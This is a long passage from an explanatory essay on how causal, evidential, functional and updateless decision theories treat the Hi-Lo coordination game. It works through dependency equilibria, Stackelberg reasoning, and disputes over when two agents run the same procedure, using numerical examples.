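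This rule favours High over a wide range of beliefs. If she thinks a match is equally likely whichever option she takes, High is worth twice as much as Low, even when that probability is only 0.1. EDT recommends Low only if she thinks a match is more than twice as likely after Low as after High, which is impossible once *h* reaches 0.5. But she might think that people who play Low are much alike, while people who play High are eccentrics who are rarely matched. If *h* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.9, High is worth 0.6 and Low 0.9, so EDT recommends Low.

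### An example in which the theories disagree

Suppose that two players learned the game years ago from the same teacher, who gave them both either a bold lesson or a cautious one. The agent has forgotten which, and thinks it 20 per cent likely that the lesson was bold. After a bold lesson, she would play High with probability 0.75 and her partner with probability 0.8. After a cautious one, the probabilities are 0.125 and 0.05. Nothing else connects their choices. Her credences in the four possible outcomes are then:

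| | Partner: High | Partner: Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: High | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Agent: Low | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

CDT uses the bottom row. Her overall credence that her partner plays High is 0.2, so High is worth 0.4 and Low is worth 0.8, and CDT recommends Low. EDT uses the other two rows separately. Given that she plays High, her credence that her partner plays High is 0.125/0.25, or 0.5. Given that she plays Low, it is 0.075/0.75, or 0.1, so her credence that her partner also plays Low is 0.9. High is therefore worth 1.0 and Low is worth 0.9, so EDT recommends High.

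The figures are consistent only if she gives herself a 25 per cent chance of playing High. Her overall credence of 0.2 must be the average of 0.5 and 0.1, weighted by the probability she gives to taking each option, and 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2.

So the theories disagree here partly because she doubts that she will play High. Suppose she becomes certain that she will play High, as EDT recommends, and her two conditional credences don't change. Her overall credence that her partner will play High then rises to 0.5. Under CDT, the expected value of High is now 1 and that of Low is 0.5, so CDT also recommends High. If she instead becomes certain that she will play Low, as CDT first recommended, her credence that her partner will play High falls to 0.1, and CDT favours Low more strongly than before. CDT recommends High once her credence that she will play High exceeds 7/12.

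In the prisoner's dilemma, no such agreement is possible. An agent who has decided on evidential grounds to cooperate with her duplicate still knows that defecting would have given her a higher payoff. This never happens to an agent who follows EDT in Hi-Lo if her playing High makes it no less likely that her partner does. Under that condition, *k* is at least 1 − *h*. If EDT favours High, 2*h* exceeds *k* and therefore 1 − *h*, so CDT also favours High once she is certain of playing it. The same reasoning applies to Low. CDT would therefore endorse EDT's choice afterwards, and the two theories disagree only about which option to settle on.

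### Equilibria for dependent choices

In a Nash equilibrium, each player makes a best reply in the causal sense, holding her expectations about her partner fixed. *Two Notions of Best Response* contrasts this with an evidential best reply, the option with the highest expected payoff when those expectations may change with the option she considers.

In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built an equilibrium concept on evidential best replies. He had first set the idea aside because he doubted that it made sense, but he returned to it to show that cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma could be rational. A dependency equilibrium assigns probabilities to the possible pairs of choices, as in the table above, so that every option a player might take is an evidential best reply. The table above is not a dependency equilibrium, because the agent plays Low three times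 in four even though her expected payoff is higher given that she plays High than given that she plays Low.

A dependency equilibrium differs from Aumann's correlated equilibrium, which also allows the players' choices to depend on each other. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and privately tells both players to play High or both to play Low. A player who hears "Low" knows that her partner heard it too, so she does best to obey. This is a correlated equilibrium of Hi-Lo, and each player gets 1.5 on average. It is not a dependency equilibrium, because a player expects 2 given that she plays High and only 1 given that she plays Low, so an evidential reasoner would never play Low. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus explain in a later paper with the same main title, *Dependency Equilibria*, that a player in Aumann's scheme considers breaking the dependence after she gets her instruction, while a player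 in theirs compares her options with the dependence left in place.

Hi-Lo has many dependency equilibria, including High-High and Low-Low. In another family of equilibria, the players always mismatch, so both options have an expected payoff of zero. Further equilibria mix matches with mismatches. For example, suppose the players both play High with probability 0.1, both play Low with probability 0.6, and mismatch in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.15. The expected payoff is then 2 × 0.1/0.25 = 0.8 for High and 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for Low, so a player has no evidential reason to prefer either, although she plays Low three times as often.

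Low-Low is on the list even though, when both players are certain to play Low, High has probability zero and the payoff conditional on it is undefined. Spohn solves this by approaching certainty through distributions that give every outcome a positive probability. Suppose each player independently plays High by mistake once in a thousand games. Given that one of them plays High, the other matches her with probability 0.001, so High is worth 0.002 and Low is worth 0.999. Low remains better as the mistakes become rarer. If the players always made their mistakes together, High would be worth 2 however rare the mistakes were. But Low-Low is still an equilibrium, because Spohn's definition requires only that some sequence of distributions supports it, and the one with independent mistakes does.

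Under the rule for Hi-Lo, an evidential decision theorist who is certain that both will play Low has *k* equal to 1, so she is content with Low as long as *h* is at most one half. That requires her to think that if she did play High, it would probably be a lapse her partner did not share. She cannot think this if her partner is a duplicate, but she may if her partner is an ordinary stranger, and then EDT leaves her at the worse match just as CDT does.

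Whether both matches count as equilibria depends on the exact definition. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) examine a stricter condition, under which all of a player's options, even those she never takes, must have equal conditional payoffs in the limit. They show that it excludes both pure equilibria of Bach or Stravinsky, a coordination game in which the players prefer different matches. In Hi-Lo it would exclude High-High, because no belief can make Low worth 2. It would keep Low-Low, because High is worth 1 when *h* is one half. Spohn's version requires only that no option do better than the ones a player takes, so it admits both matches.

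Spohn and colleagues prove that if some outcome is at least as good for every player as a dependency equilibrium, that outcome is a dependency equilibrium too. High-High is therefore always available to players who reason this way. They also prove that no player in a dependency equilibrium can expect less than she could guarantee herself whatever the other did. In Hi-Lo a player cannot guarantee herself anything, so this result excludes none of the bad equilibria. They note that a further rule of choosing the equilibrium that is best for everyone would select High-High, as it would among Nash equilibria, but they do not defend such a rule. They concede that equilibrium selection looks like a more pressing problem on their account than on the usual one. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes dependency equilibria as capturing "complete collaboration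 among players", but this description does not fit the equilibria in which players are certain to frustrate each other.

### Projecting one's own choice

In *Evidential Equilibria*, the economists al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2015) include the agent's beliefs about similarity in the description of the game by giving each player a "social projection function", which specifies what she expects the others to do for each strategy she might adopt. She reasons causally if the function is constant and evidentially if it varies with her strategy. If it is the identity function, she expects her partner to play High with the same probability as she does. If that probability is *x*, her expected payoff in Hi-Lo is 2*x*² + (1 − *x*)². This is 2 when she is certain to play High, 1 when she is certain to play Low, and below 2 for every mixture, so she plays High.

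In an evidential equilibrium, each player does what is best given her own projection function, even if her expectations are mistaken. If the expectations are also correct, it is a consistent evidential equilibrium. Two players with identity functions reach High-High, while two players who each expect Low from the other, whatever they do themselves, reach Low-Low. Both outcomes are consistent because the players predict each other correctly. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami prove that suitable constant functions support any Nash equilibrium as a consistent evidential equilibrium.

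A player's projection function may also neither copy her own choice nor ignore it. al-Nowaihi and Dhami describe a "contrast effect", in which a player expects the other to do the opposite of what she does. In Hi-Lo, such a player expects a payoff of 3*x*(1 − *x*), which is highest when she tosses a fair coin. If both players think this way, both toss coins, their expectations are correct, and each gets 0.75 on average. But either would average 1 by always playing High against a coin-tossing partner. Spohn and colleagues say that for two players the consistent equilibria are identical to their dependency equilibria, apart from the technical point that a projection function takes in whole mixed strategies where they use single options. Because of this difference, the coin-tossers are in a consistent equilibrium but not a dependency equilibrium, since with independent tosses High is worth 1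 and Low is worth 0.5.

al-Nowaihi and Dhami do not think that evidential reasoning is valid. They regard it as a heuristic, a quick method that people use without noticing, and they illustrate its fault with the Calvinist doctrine of predestination. God has already decided whom to save. Good works are a burden and cannot alter that decision, so a believer would do better without them if he is saved and also if he is not. If he takes his good works as a sign that he is saved, evidential reasoning tells him to do them anyway. Their objection is that whatever is best in both cases must be best when one does not know which case one is in. It has some force against cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but none against playing High in Hi-Lo, where the best option differs between the two cases.

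### The Stackelberg heuristic

Colman and Bacharach (1997), in *Payoff Dominance and the Stackelberg Heuristic*, explained the choice of High by a different assumption about the partner. A player who uses the heuristic, which is named after a model of two firms in which one moves first and the other responds, assumes that her partner will anticipate her choice and make his best reply. She works out his reply to each of her options and chooses the one that gives her the highest payoff. In Hi-Lo, the best reply to High is High, which gives her 2, and the best reply to Low is Low, which gives her 1. She therefore plays High, and a partner who reasons in the same way does too.

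If the strategies that players choose in this way form a Nash equilibrium, the game is "Stackelberg-soluble". Colman and Bacharach prove that every game of common interests, in which one outcome is best for all players, is soluble. Colman and Stirk (1998), in *Stackelberg Reasoning in Mixed-Motive Games*, classify the prisoner's dilemma as soluble and Chicken as not soluble.

Colman and Bacharach list "evidentialism" among the keywords of their article, and the heuristic does have the form of an evidential calculation, because the player's expectation of her partner changes with the option she considers. In Hi-Lo it even gives her the same expectations as a duplicate would. But a partner who makes the best reply is not always a partner who does the same thing, and other games bring out the difference:

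| Game | EDT with a duplicate | Stackelberg heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | High: 2 against 1 | High: 2 against 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate: $1,000,000 against $1,000 | Defect: $1,000 against nothing |
| Anti-matching game | 0 from either option | 1 from either option |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to either option, so a Stackelberg reasoner expects her partner to defect whatever she does and defects herself. The heuristic therefore differs from reasoning from similarity. EDT would recommend the heuristic to someone who believed that her partner foresaw her choice and replied in his own interest.

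Hardly anyone has grounds to believe this of a stranger in another room. If the partner saw her choice before making his own, her choice would cause his reply, and CDT would recommend High too. A causal decision theorist can therefore say that the heuristic is good reasoning for a game in which the partner sees her choice, but that the players are not in that game. al-Nowaihi and Dhami class it with evidential reasoning among the "radical" heuristics, which relax the standard assumptions of game theory. They contrast these with "conservative" heuristics such as payoff dominance, which only narrow down the Nash equilibria. The belief in foresight need not be strong, however, because if the partner foresees her choice with the same probability whichever option she takes, *h* and *k* are equal, and EDT recommends High even when he is usually wrong.

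### Where the dependence comes from

Because neither player's choice causes the other's, game theorists usually infer that the choices are also evidentially independent. Spohn and colleagues call this inference a fallacy. They appeal to Reichenbach's principle that a correlation between two events may come from a common cause. For example, the two prisoners in the original story have a long history of committing crimes together, which may have shaped how both of them think. A player who believes in a common cause can reason from similarity without falsely believing that their own choice influences the other player's, which is the mistake some economists have in mind when they dismiss such reasoning as "magical thinking".

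Spohn and colleagues argue that an agent's choice can share earlier causes with her partner's, because decision theory itself explains a person's choice by her beliefs and desires, and these have a history. This answers the objection that CDT treats the act as independent of its usual causes, which would leave the two choices no common cause. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (Spohn 2003) develops models in which the agent includes her own decision situation in the causal picture. These models explain how choices can be correlated without influencing each other. They do not show how strongly a stranger's choice is correlated with one's own, or that the correlation favours High. The teacher in the earlier example connected the players' choices, most probably by making both players cautious.

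A common cause can also mislead an evidential reasoner. *Two Notions of Best Response* describes a player who faces a wizard. On even turns, he curses her with probability 0.8, and she does best to eat an unpleasant toad that weakens the curse. On odd turns, he curses her with probability 0.5, and she is indifferent about eating it. She nearly always eats the toad on even turns and eats it half the time on odd turns. If she forgets which turn it is, not eating the toad becomes evidence that the turn is odd and a curse less likely. EDT then recommends not eating it, although eating it is at least as good on every turn. The same reversal cannot happen in Hi-Lo if, in every situation the player might be in, her partner's choice is independent of hers and High is at least as good as Low. High is then worth at least two thirds in each situation and Low at most two thirds, so averaging over the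 situations cannot reverse their order.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a dependence between players' decisions that comes from their own beliefs. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the pairs of decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike". A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true. Two Hi-Lo players who both believe that they will decide alike compare a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1 and both play High, which confirms the belief. If they instead believe that they will decide differently, neither has a reason to prefer one option, because each expects a payoff of 0 from both. In the prisoner's dilemma, Armstrong notes, the belief that they will decide differently makes itself false, because it leads both players to defect.

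"We will both play Low" is also self-confirming, since each player who believes it does best to play Low. So the fact that a belief would come true gives a player no reason to adopt one linking rather than another. Armstrong even suggests that CDT accepts a self-confirming linking of its own, on which the other agent maximizes her payoff as if the decisions were independent. "We will decide alike" still has the advantage that it leaves both matches open, so the players can choose the one with the better payoffs. But it comes true only if the partner believes it too. Armstrong's ideal agents adopt self-confirming linkings with any agent who would do the same, so each still has to know that she is dealing with such an agent.

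A linking may also fail if the players are not quite identical. Suppose each has an even chance of getting a private bonus for playing Low, whatever her partner does. If the bonus is 0.5, a player who believes that they will decide alike expects 2 from High and at most 1.5 from Low, so both play High and the belief is true. If the bonus is 1.5, a player who gets it expects 2 from High and 2.5 from Low, so she plays Low, while a player without it plays High. The belief is then false whenever only one of them gets the bonus. Armstrong leaves aside linkings that are likely but not certain, which are the ones that most people could reasonably believe in.

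### What an agent learns from her own act

In the teacher example, the agent's act is evidence about her partner only because she has forgotten the lesson. Suppose that before choosing, she notices whether she feels inclined or reluctant to play High, and can tell from this which lesson she had. If it was the bold lesson, her partner plays High with probability 0.8 whatever she does, so High has an expected value of 1.6 and Low 0.2. If it was the cautious lesson, High has an expected value of 0.1 and Low 0.95. In either case, EDT and CDT now assign the same values to her options, so they recommend the same act.

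This is an instance of a general objection to treating one's choice as evidence. A person's act is evidence about other people only because it is a sign of the beliefs, desires and habits that produced it, which those people may share. If she already knows her own reasons, the act gives her no further evidence about them. Eells developed an argument of this kind in defense of EDT, to try to show that it agrees with CDT for agents who know their own reasons. The same argument counts against the hope that EDT would lead players to High where CDT does not.

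The objection applies even to an agent who can't tell which lesson she had. Her estimate of *h* is based on how people behave when they follow their inclinations. If she plays High because she has worked through EDT's formula, her act no longer reflects the lesson, so it shouldn't raise her credence above 0.2 that her partner plays High. EDT then recommends Low, as CDT does. Her act might still be evidence that her partner has worked through the same formula, but she would need some reason to think he is the kind of person who would.

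Spohn and colleagues resist the idea that an agent infers what the others will do from knowledge of her own state. She is in that state and aware of it. They treat the state as part of a social pattern and ask whether she could be content with her place in the pattern or would do better, on average, in a different state. This explains how a pattern of dependent choices might persist. It is less clear that it helps a player who knows her state decide what to do, because she can wish she had come to the game in a different state without having a reason to act as if she had.

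An evidentialist has a better reply when the partner deliberates as the agent does. The agent can know her reasons without knowing what she will conclude from them, just as a person can read every figure in a long sum without knowing the total. If the partner is a duplicate, the duplicate will reach the same conclusion as she does. Until she finishes deliberating, she is uncertain about both choices, and knowing all her reasons does not stop her choice from being evidence about the duplicate's. The teacher's lesson is different because it works through inclinations that she can observe before she decides.

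A critic may answer that Hi-Lo, unlike a long sum, is simple enough for an agent who understands her own reasons to predict what she will choose. Suppose she predicts that she and her partner will both play Low. Playing High would then be a departure from her own reasoning, and its value depends on whether her partner would depart from his too. An exact duplicate would, so *h* is 1 and she should play High. An evidentialist paired with a duplicate therefore could not have predicted Low. A partner who shares her reasons but doesn't depart from them when she does would probably still play Low. If she expects Low from such a partner, EDT recommends that she play it too.

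## Functional decision theory and the problem of labels

A functional decision theorist who plays Hi-Lo with her duplicate asks what the procedure they are both running should return. Yudkowsky and Soares spell out this reasoning for the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent asks how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude. In Hi-Lo, both players play whatever the procedure returns, so she gets 2 if it returns High and 1 if it returns Low. She therefore plays High. She doesn't consider the two mismatched outcomes, because no single output could produce them. Her starting expectations make no difference, whereas under CDT they could lead duplicates to play Low.

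Regan's Whiff tried to reach the same result by claiming that Poof would push if he did, and Regan objected that each choice would then have to determine the other. FDT avoids this circularity by letting one function determine both choices. Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that the agent controls her algorithm and, because her twin has the same algorithm, also controls what her twin's algorithm returns. A causal decision theorist will not count this as control, just as she would not count Leslie's quasi-causing as causing. But the argument includes a premise that Whiff's lacked, namely that the partner runs the same procedure.

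### Where FDT and EDT come apart

EDT also compares 2 with 1 here. It gets these numbers from the agent's credences about the duplicate conditional on her own act, whereas FDT gets them by supposing a different output and working out what would follow.

EDT and FDT differ in how they treat options that the agent has already ruled out. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an evidential decision theorist ignores any option to which she gives probability zero, so if she is certain she will play Low, she plays Low. They conclude, following Spohn, that sufficiently extreme beliefs could make her do anything. FDT avoids this problem because supposing an output does not involve dividing by one's credence in it. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* disputes the criticism of EDT. Many philosophers think that a conditional probability can exist even when the condition has probability zero. And if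 the value of High were undefined, it would not follow that Low was better.

FDT also differs from EDT by ignoring some correlations that EDT counts. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so EDT in its plain form recommends abstaining. FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion does not depend on what the agent's decision procedure returns.

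The example of the teacher's forgotten lesson, in which EDT recommended High and CDT recommended Low, has the same structure. If the lesson shaped only the players' inclinations, the partner's choice does not depend on the output of the agent's procedure. FDT then uses the agent's overall credence that her partner plays High, as CDT does, and recommends Low. If the teacher had instead taught them a method of deciding that they both still used, the partner's choice would depend on that method's output, and FDT would recommend High.

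### A partner who may be a copy

The agent may be unsure whether her partner runs the same procedure. Let *c* be the probability that he does, and suppose that otherwise he plays High with probability *p*, whatever her procedure returns. If her procedure returns High, he plays High with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. If it returns Low, he plays Low with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*). The values are therefore:

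High: 2 × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*]

Low: *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

High is better when *c* exceeds (1 − *c*)(1 − 3*p*). The left side is what she gains from High if her partner is a copy, 2 instead of 1, multiplied by the probability that he is one. The right side is what she loses on average if he is not. Solving for *c* gives these thresholds:

| Probability that a non-copy plays High | High is better if *c* is above |
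|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 7/17, or about 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 2/7, or about 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1/11, or about 0.09 |

When *p* is above 1/3, there is no threshold, because High is the best reply even to a partner who is certainly not a copy.

Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.4. Under FDT, High is worth 1.04 and Low is worth 0.88, so FDT recommends High. EDT gives the same figures if playing High is no evidence about which kind of partner she has. Under CDT, she also needs a credence about her own choice, because a copy will do whatever she does. If her credence that she will play High is *x*, her credence that her partner will play High is 0.4*x* + 0.12. CDT recommends High if this is above one third, which requires *x* to be above 8/15, and Low if it is below. Its recommendation therefore depends on how strongly she already expects to play High.

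The threshold for *c* can be much higher with other prizes. If non-copies always play Low, the agent is sure to win the lesser prize *w* by playing Low, since copies and non-copies will both match her. Playing High wins her the greater prize *b* only if her partner is a copy, so *c* must exceed *w*/*b* for High to be the better choice. This threshold is 1/100 with prizes of 100 and 1, but 10/11 with prizes of 11 and 10. An agent who follows FDT may therefore need to be very confident that her partner is a copy before she plays High for a slightly larger prize.

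In this calculation, *c* is the probability that the partner runs exactly the same procedure as the agent, not a measure of how much he resembles her. Thinking like her in most respects does not give a brother a 70 per cent chance of being her duplicate, so using the formula for him would require some way to turn his resemblance into a number.

### The objection to shared procedures

In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that no such number exists. He asks whether changing one's own algorithm would also change that of a brother, an almost exact copy, or the next version of the same language model. The question is about a mathematically impossible world, and he sees no fact that could settle how a different function would behave there. An agent can estimate how likely her partner is to play High if she does, but that is an evidential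 calculation. FDT needs a connection that is more than statistical, or it would treat the lesion as EDT does.

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), doubts that there is always a fact even about whether two systems run the *same* algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that adds a minus sign to every answer that would normally lack one and omits it from every answer that would normally have one. If the sign means "minus" in that country, the second calculator calculates the answer and then returns its negative. If the sign means "plus" there, both machines do the same thing and differ only in notation. In MacAskill's view, which algorithm each machine runs depends on how someone interprets its symbols. Most accounts of physical computation also imply that any process runs many algorithms at once, which makes the problem worse. Part of the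 American economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's procedure. Supposing that the procedure had a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different too.

MacAskill also objects that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithm. Scots might tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English two, so a predictor could rely on nationality alone. Under FDT this would be a mere correlation, so FDT recommends the same choice as CDT. The equivalent in Hi-Lo is a partner from the agent's own country, where people mostly play alike because of their upbringing. If upbringing is the usual reason strangers choose alike, FDT will seldom improve on CDT in games between strangers.

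He adds that one could construct a series of cases running from a mere regularity to a full prediction, each barely different from the last, and that FDT's verdict must suddenly change somewhere in the series. A defender can answer that *c* might rise gradually along the series. The verdict in Hi-Lo would still change at the threshold, but High and Low are worth the same there, and every theory that maximizes expected value has such thresholds. This is a good answer if *c* represents uncertainty about a fact, but it does not help if the agent knows everything physical about her partner and there is still no fact about whether he runs her procedure, because then she has nothing to be uncertain about.

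Schwarz's main worry is about what would follow if the procedure gave a different output, and it arises even when everyone agrees about who is running the procedure. Suppose the procedure in fact returns High. To find the value of Low, the agent has to suppose that it returns Low, which is mathematically false. Mathematicians also suppose falsehoods when they prove something by contradiction, and they accept whatever follows, including absurdities. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, Low would have a payoff of 1, but also of 2 and of any other amount. It is also unclear whether the agent's credences under such a supposition would still be probabilities, since she would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the procedure returns High, while supposing that it returns Low.

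Because Yudkowsky and Soares give no account of these suppositions, MacAskill calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

### What defenders can say

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions, and people can often tell when someone is predicting them and what difference this should make. FDT also needs only answers to questions such as what a particular partner would do if the agent's procedure returned Low, not a theory of all impossible suppositions. It takes a map of what depends on what as an input, just as Pearl's version of CDT takes a causal map. But Pearl also explained how to discover causal maps from observation, and FDT still lacks a method for discovering its maps.

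Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with one that is merely false, namely that the agent is the kind of agent who plays Low in this problem. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops a similar idea. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to a particular function, which could not have returned anything else, or to whichever function the agent uses, which could have been a different one. The second reading suits most people better because they do not know which function they use. On that reading, the supposition describes a way things could have been. Kocurek prefers CDT, but he thinks the second reading is enough to give the verdicts FDT's supporters want in the standard problems.

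In a matching game, the second reading works better for duplicates that were copied from the agent, because if she had been a different kind of agent, the copy would have been different too. But Leslie's double in the other half of the universe was not copied from her. Nothing in either one's history suggests that the double would also have been different if Leslie had been the kind of agent who plays Low. To keep the connection between them, she has to suppose something about the function itself, which brings back the impossible supposition.

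Kocurek accepts that the problem remains for agents who are certain which algorithm they use, and that artificial agents with access to their own source code might be in this position, but he argues that it can still be solved. Philosophers have several accounts of impossible suppositions. On the one he favours, someone who supposes something impossible temporarily reinterprets the words she uses to state it, so her credences can still obey the laws of probability as the theorist states them. It remains an open question which account would serve FDT best.

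*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) offers a more practical reply. It replaces the search for a definition of sameness with a test of whether the agent can construct a translation between her procedure and another process. She first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes whose outputs correspond to hers under some relabelling, and finds the output that would be best if the correspondence held. She calculates the expected value of this output from the probability that the correspondence holds, assuming that if it doesn't, the world behaves as CDT expects. She chooses the output if its expected value is higher than that of CDT's option. In Hi-Lo, this is the calculation with *c*.

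On this approach, the two calculators are equivalent because anyone can translate between them by adding or removing a minus sign. The economy isn't treated as equivalent to an agent's choices because nobody has found a translation between them that she could use. Evidence for a translation can come from identical code on different machines, from different programs that do the same task, or from a long search that finds no input on which two processes diverge. A translation can also be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer but differ in everything else.

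The pragmatic version answers MacAskill's question about the calculators, but it makes the theory's advice depend on how good the agent is at finding translations. If she finds none, she follows CDT, which in Hi-Lo requires a credence about her partner's choice. Another problem arises when two players are alike except in this skill. The one who discovers their similarity might play High while the other misses it, follows CDT and plays Low. The first player would then have been wrong about the similarity that mattered, because the search for a translation is part of the procedure that produces the choice.

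A comment under Bentham's Bulldog's essay shows in detail how a translation might work. The commenter imagines playing the prisoner's dilemma with a twin. She sits in a red room and he sits in a blue one, and their programs are in two languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. Swapping "red" and "blue" in every step by which her program reaches "cooperate" gives another valid computation, for someone in the twin's room. Translating the letters does not change what a program does, so the twin's program cooperates too. She assumes that her program cooperates and deduces what follows, so the argument does not require an impossible world.

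The translation works because the swapped words do not name the options, but in a matching game they might. Suppose the players have to name the same colour, and each is inclined to name the colour of her own room. Swapping "red" with "blue" throughout still gives a valid computation, but it now implies that when one player says "red" the other says "blue", so their answers are perfectly dependent and never match.

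### Breaking the tie between heads and tails

In the plain matching game, heads and tails are each worth 1 to an agent who plays with her duplicate, so they tie under EDT and FDT. She still has to choose one, perhaps the first in alphabetical order. Her duplicate breaks the tie the same way, so they match.

Two functional decision theorists could make identical calculations, find the same tie, and then break it differently, one alphabetically and the other by repeating her last choice. In Hi-Lo this would not matter, because the calculation leaves no tie, but in the matching game it determines whether they win. If they share a tie-breaking habit with probability *s*, and otherwise their habits agree half the time, they match with probability (1 + *s*)/2. FDT's formula selects the output with the highest value but doesn't specify a choice when two outputs have the same value, so the "procedure"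 that the players need to share must include a way to break ties as well as the theory.

Using FDT to choose a habit would replace the tie between the options with a tie between habits. "Always take the first in the alphabet" and "always take the last" are worth the same if her partner will adopt whichever she adopts.

### Two games that differ by a renaming

Duplicates win the matching game and lose the anti-matching game, although the two tables differ only in how one player's actions are labeled. Suppose two players sit in identical rooms, each with a left and a right button. One button shows heads on a screen elsewhere and the other shows tails, and the players win if they both show the same side. In the first version, the left button shows heads for both players. In the second, one player's wires are crossed, so that player's left button shows tails. Both players know which version they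 are in, but not whose wires are crossed. Duplicates press the same button, so they always win the first version and, unless they can randomize separately, always lose the second.

Crossing the wires amounts to renaming one player's buttons, which game theorists usually treat as harmless. The renaming turns the Nash equilibria of one game into those of the other, and two unconnected players who toss coins win half the time in both. But EDT and FDT treat the games differently when the players are duplicates, because both theories assign each button a value of 1 in the first version and 0 in the second.

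No decision theory could avoid the difference. Duplicates without separate sources of randomness press the same button whatever theory they follow, even one that treats the two versions as equivalent. Still, the two games count against the hope that a theory that accounts for dependence would give a single solution for every payoff table. Whether duplicates can win depends on which of one player's options goes with which of the other's when they reason alike, and the table does not include this information.

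One could reply that the two versions are different games, because a proper renaming should preserve everything that matters to the players, including that correspondence. This is fair, but it requires adding a physical fact about the players to the description of the game. That fact may be hard to establish for strangers who merely reason alike. The names "heads" and "tails" provide a correspondence only if both players attach the same importance to them.

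### Coins and signals

Duplicates do better in the anti-matching game if each flips a separate coin. If their shared procedure returns "say heads with probability *x*", their answers differ with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). This is highest when *x* is one half, and they then win half the time, as often as two unconnected players would. But the coins have to be independent. Exact duplicates in identical surroundings might also get the same result from their random number generators, in which case they would lose every time.

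An agent who follows FDT can have a positive reason to randomize here. Suppose that her partner has an even chance of being her duplicate, and that otherwise he always says tails. If she always says heads, she wins only against the non-duplicate, which is half the time. If she says heads with probability three quarters, she wins three quarters of the time against the non-duplicate and three eighths of the time against the duplicate, which averages to 56.25% of the time. Under CDT, the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of the two options, so randomizing can never beat choosing the better one.

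Communication can raise the chance of success further, but only with independent coins. Suppose that each duplicate tosses a coin ten times, reads the results as a number and sends it to the other. If the numbers differ, the player with the smaller one says heads and the other says tails. If they are the same, each tosses once more and says whatever comes up. They fail only if both the numbers and the last tosses match, which has a probability of 1 in 2,048. Without independent coins, each would receive the same message she had sent and learn nothing. In distributed computing, the study of how separate machines work together, solving the problem of getting identical machines to agree does not solve the problem of getting them to differ.

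An outside signal could also separate the players. A traffic light lets two drivers act differently by showing red to one and green to the other, and Aumann's mediator could privately tell one player "heads" and the other "tails". The players have to receive different signals, because duplicates who see the same light will respond the same way. Different signals mean that their situations are no longer exactly similar. The players also have to respond by the same rule, because if two drivers had never agreed what red and green meant, one might stop at red and the other at green.

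### Wei Dai's numbered copies

The simplest signal is a number. Suppose one copy sees a 1 and the other sees a 2, and they win only if they choose differently. They can win if copy 1 says heads and copy 2 says tails. Wei Dai used such a case in 2010 to show a fault in his own updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. As *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, an updateless agent tries to act as if she had already made every commitment she would have wanted to make. In the first version of the theory, she evaluates each act without updating on what she has observed.

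The difficulty arises when copy 1 asks what would follow if the procedure returned heads on seeing a 1. The answer depends on what the procedure returns on seeing a 2, a different input, and the theory does not specify how the two outputs are related. If she finds no connection, she has no reason to prefer heads or tails. She might then choose heads because it comes first in the alphabet, and copy 2, facing the same tie and breaking it the same way, would also choose heads.

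Schwarz asks, about FDT in general, whether an agent who supposes that her procedure gives a different output in one problem may hold fixed what it returns in another. If copy 1 holds fixed the output on seeing a 2, she needs a prior expectation about her partner, as a causal decision theorist playing with a stranger does. If she lets that output vary with her own, she may conclude that both copies will always say the same thing and that she cannot win.

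Wei Dai's solution was to choose a whole policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation, before looking up the act for the observation actually made. There are four policies:

| On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 |
| Tails | Heads | 1 |
| Tails | Tails | 0 |

Neither copy uses her number to rank the policies, so both get the same ranking. Two policies tie for first place, and the copies break the tie by the same habit, perhaps by taking the first alphabetically, so they choose the same policy. Copy 1 then says heads and copy 2 says tails. Duplicates are still guaranteed to choose alike, but they are now choosing policies, so their acts can differ.

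A defender of the earlier version could say that it also permits success, since an agent with suitable beliefs about how her outputs are related would choose correctly. But the theory does not specify how she should form those beliefs, and she would not need them if she chose a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that agents also choose policies in their preferred version of FDT, and that this makes a difference in some multi-agent problems.

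Choosing policies doesn't help duplicates who have no numbers, because they make the same observation and any policy without randomness gives them the same act. Even players with numbers still need a common way of breaking ties between policies. If two functional decision theorists had different habits, the one who saw the number 1 might adopt "heads on 1, tails on 2" while the one who saw 2 adopted the reverse, and both would say heads.

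### Agents that share a method but not labels

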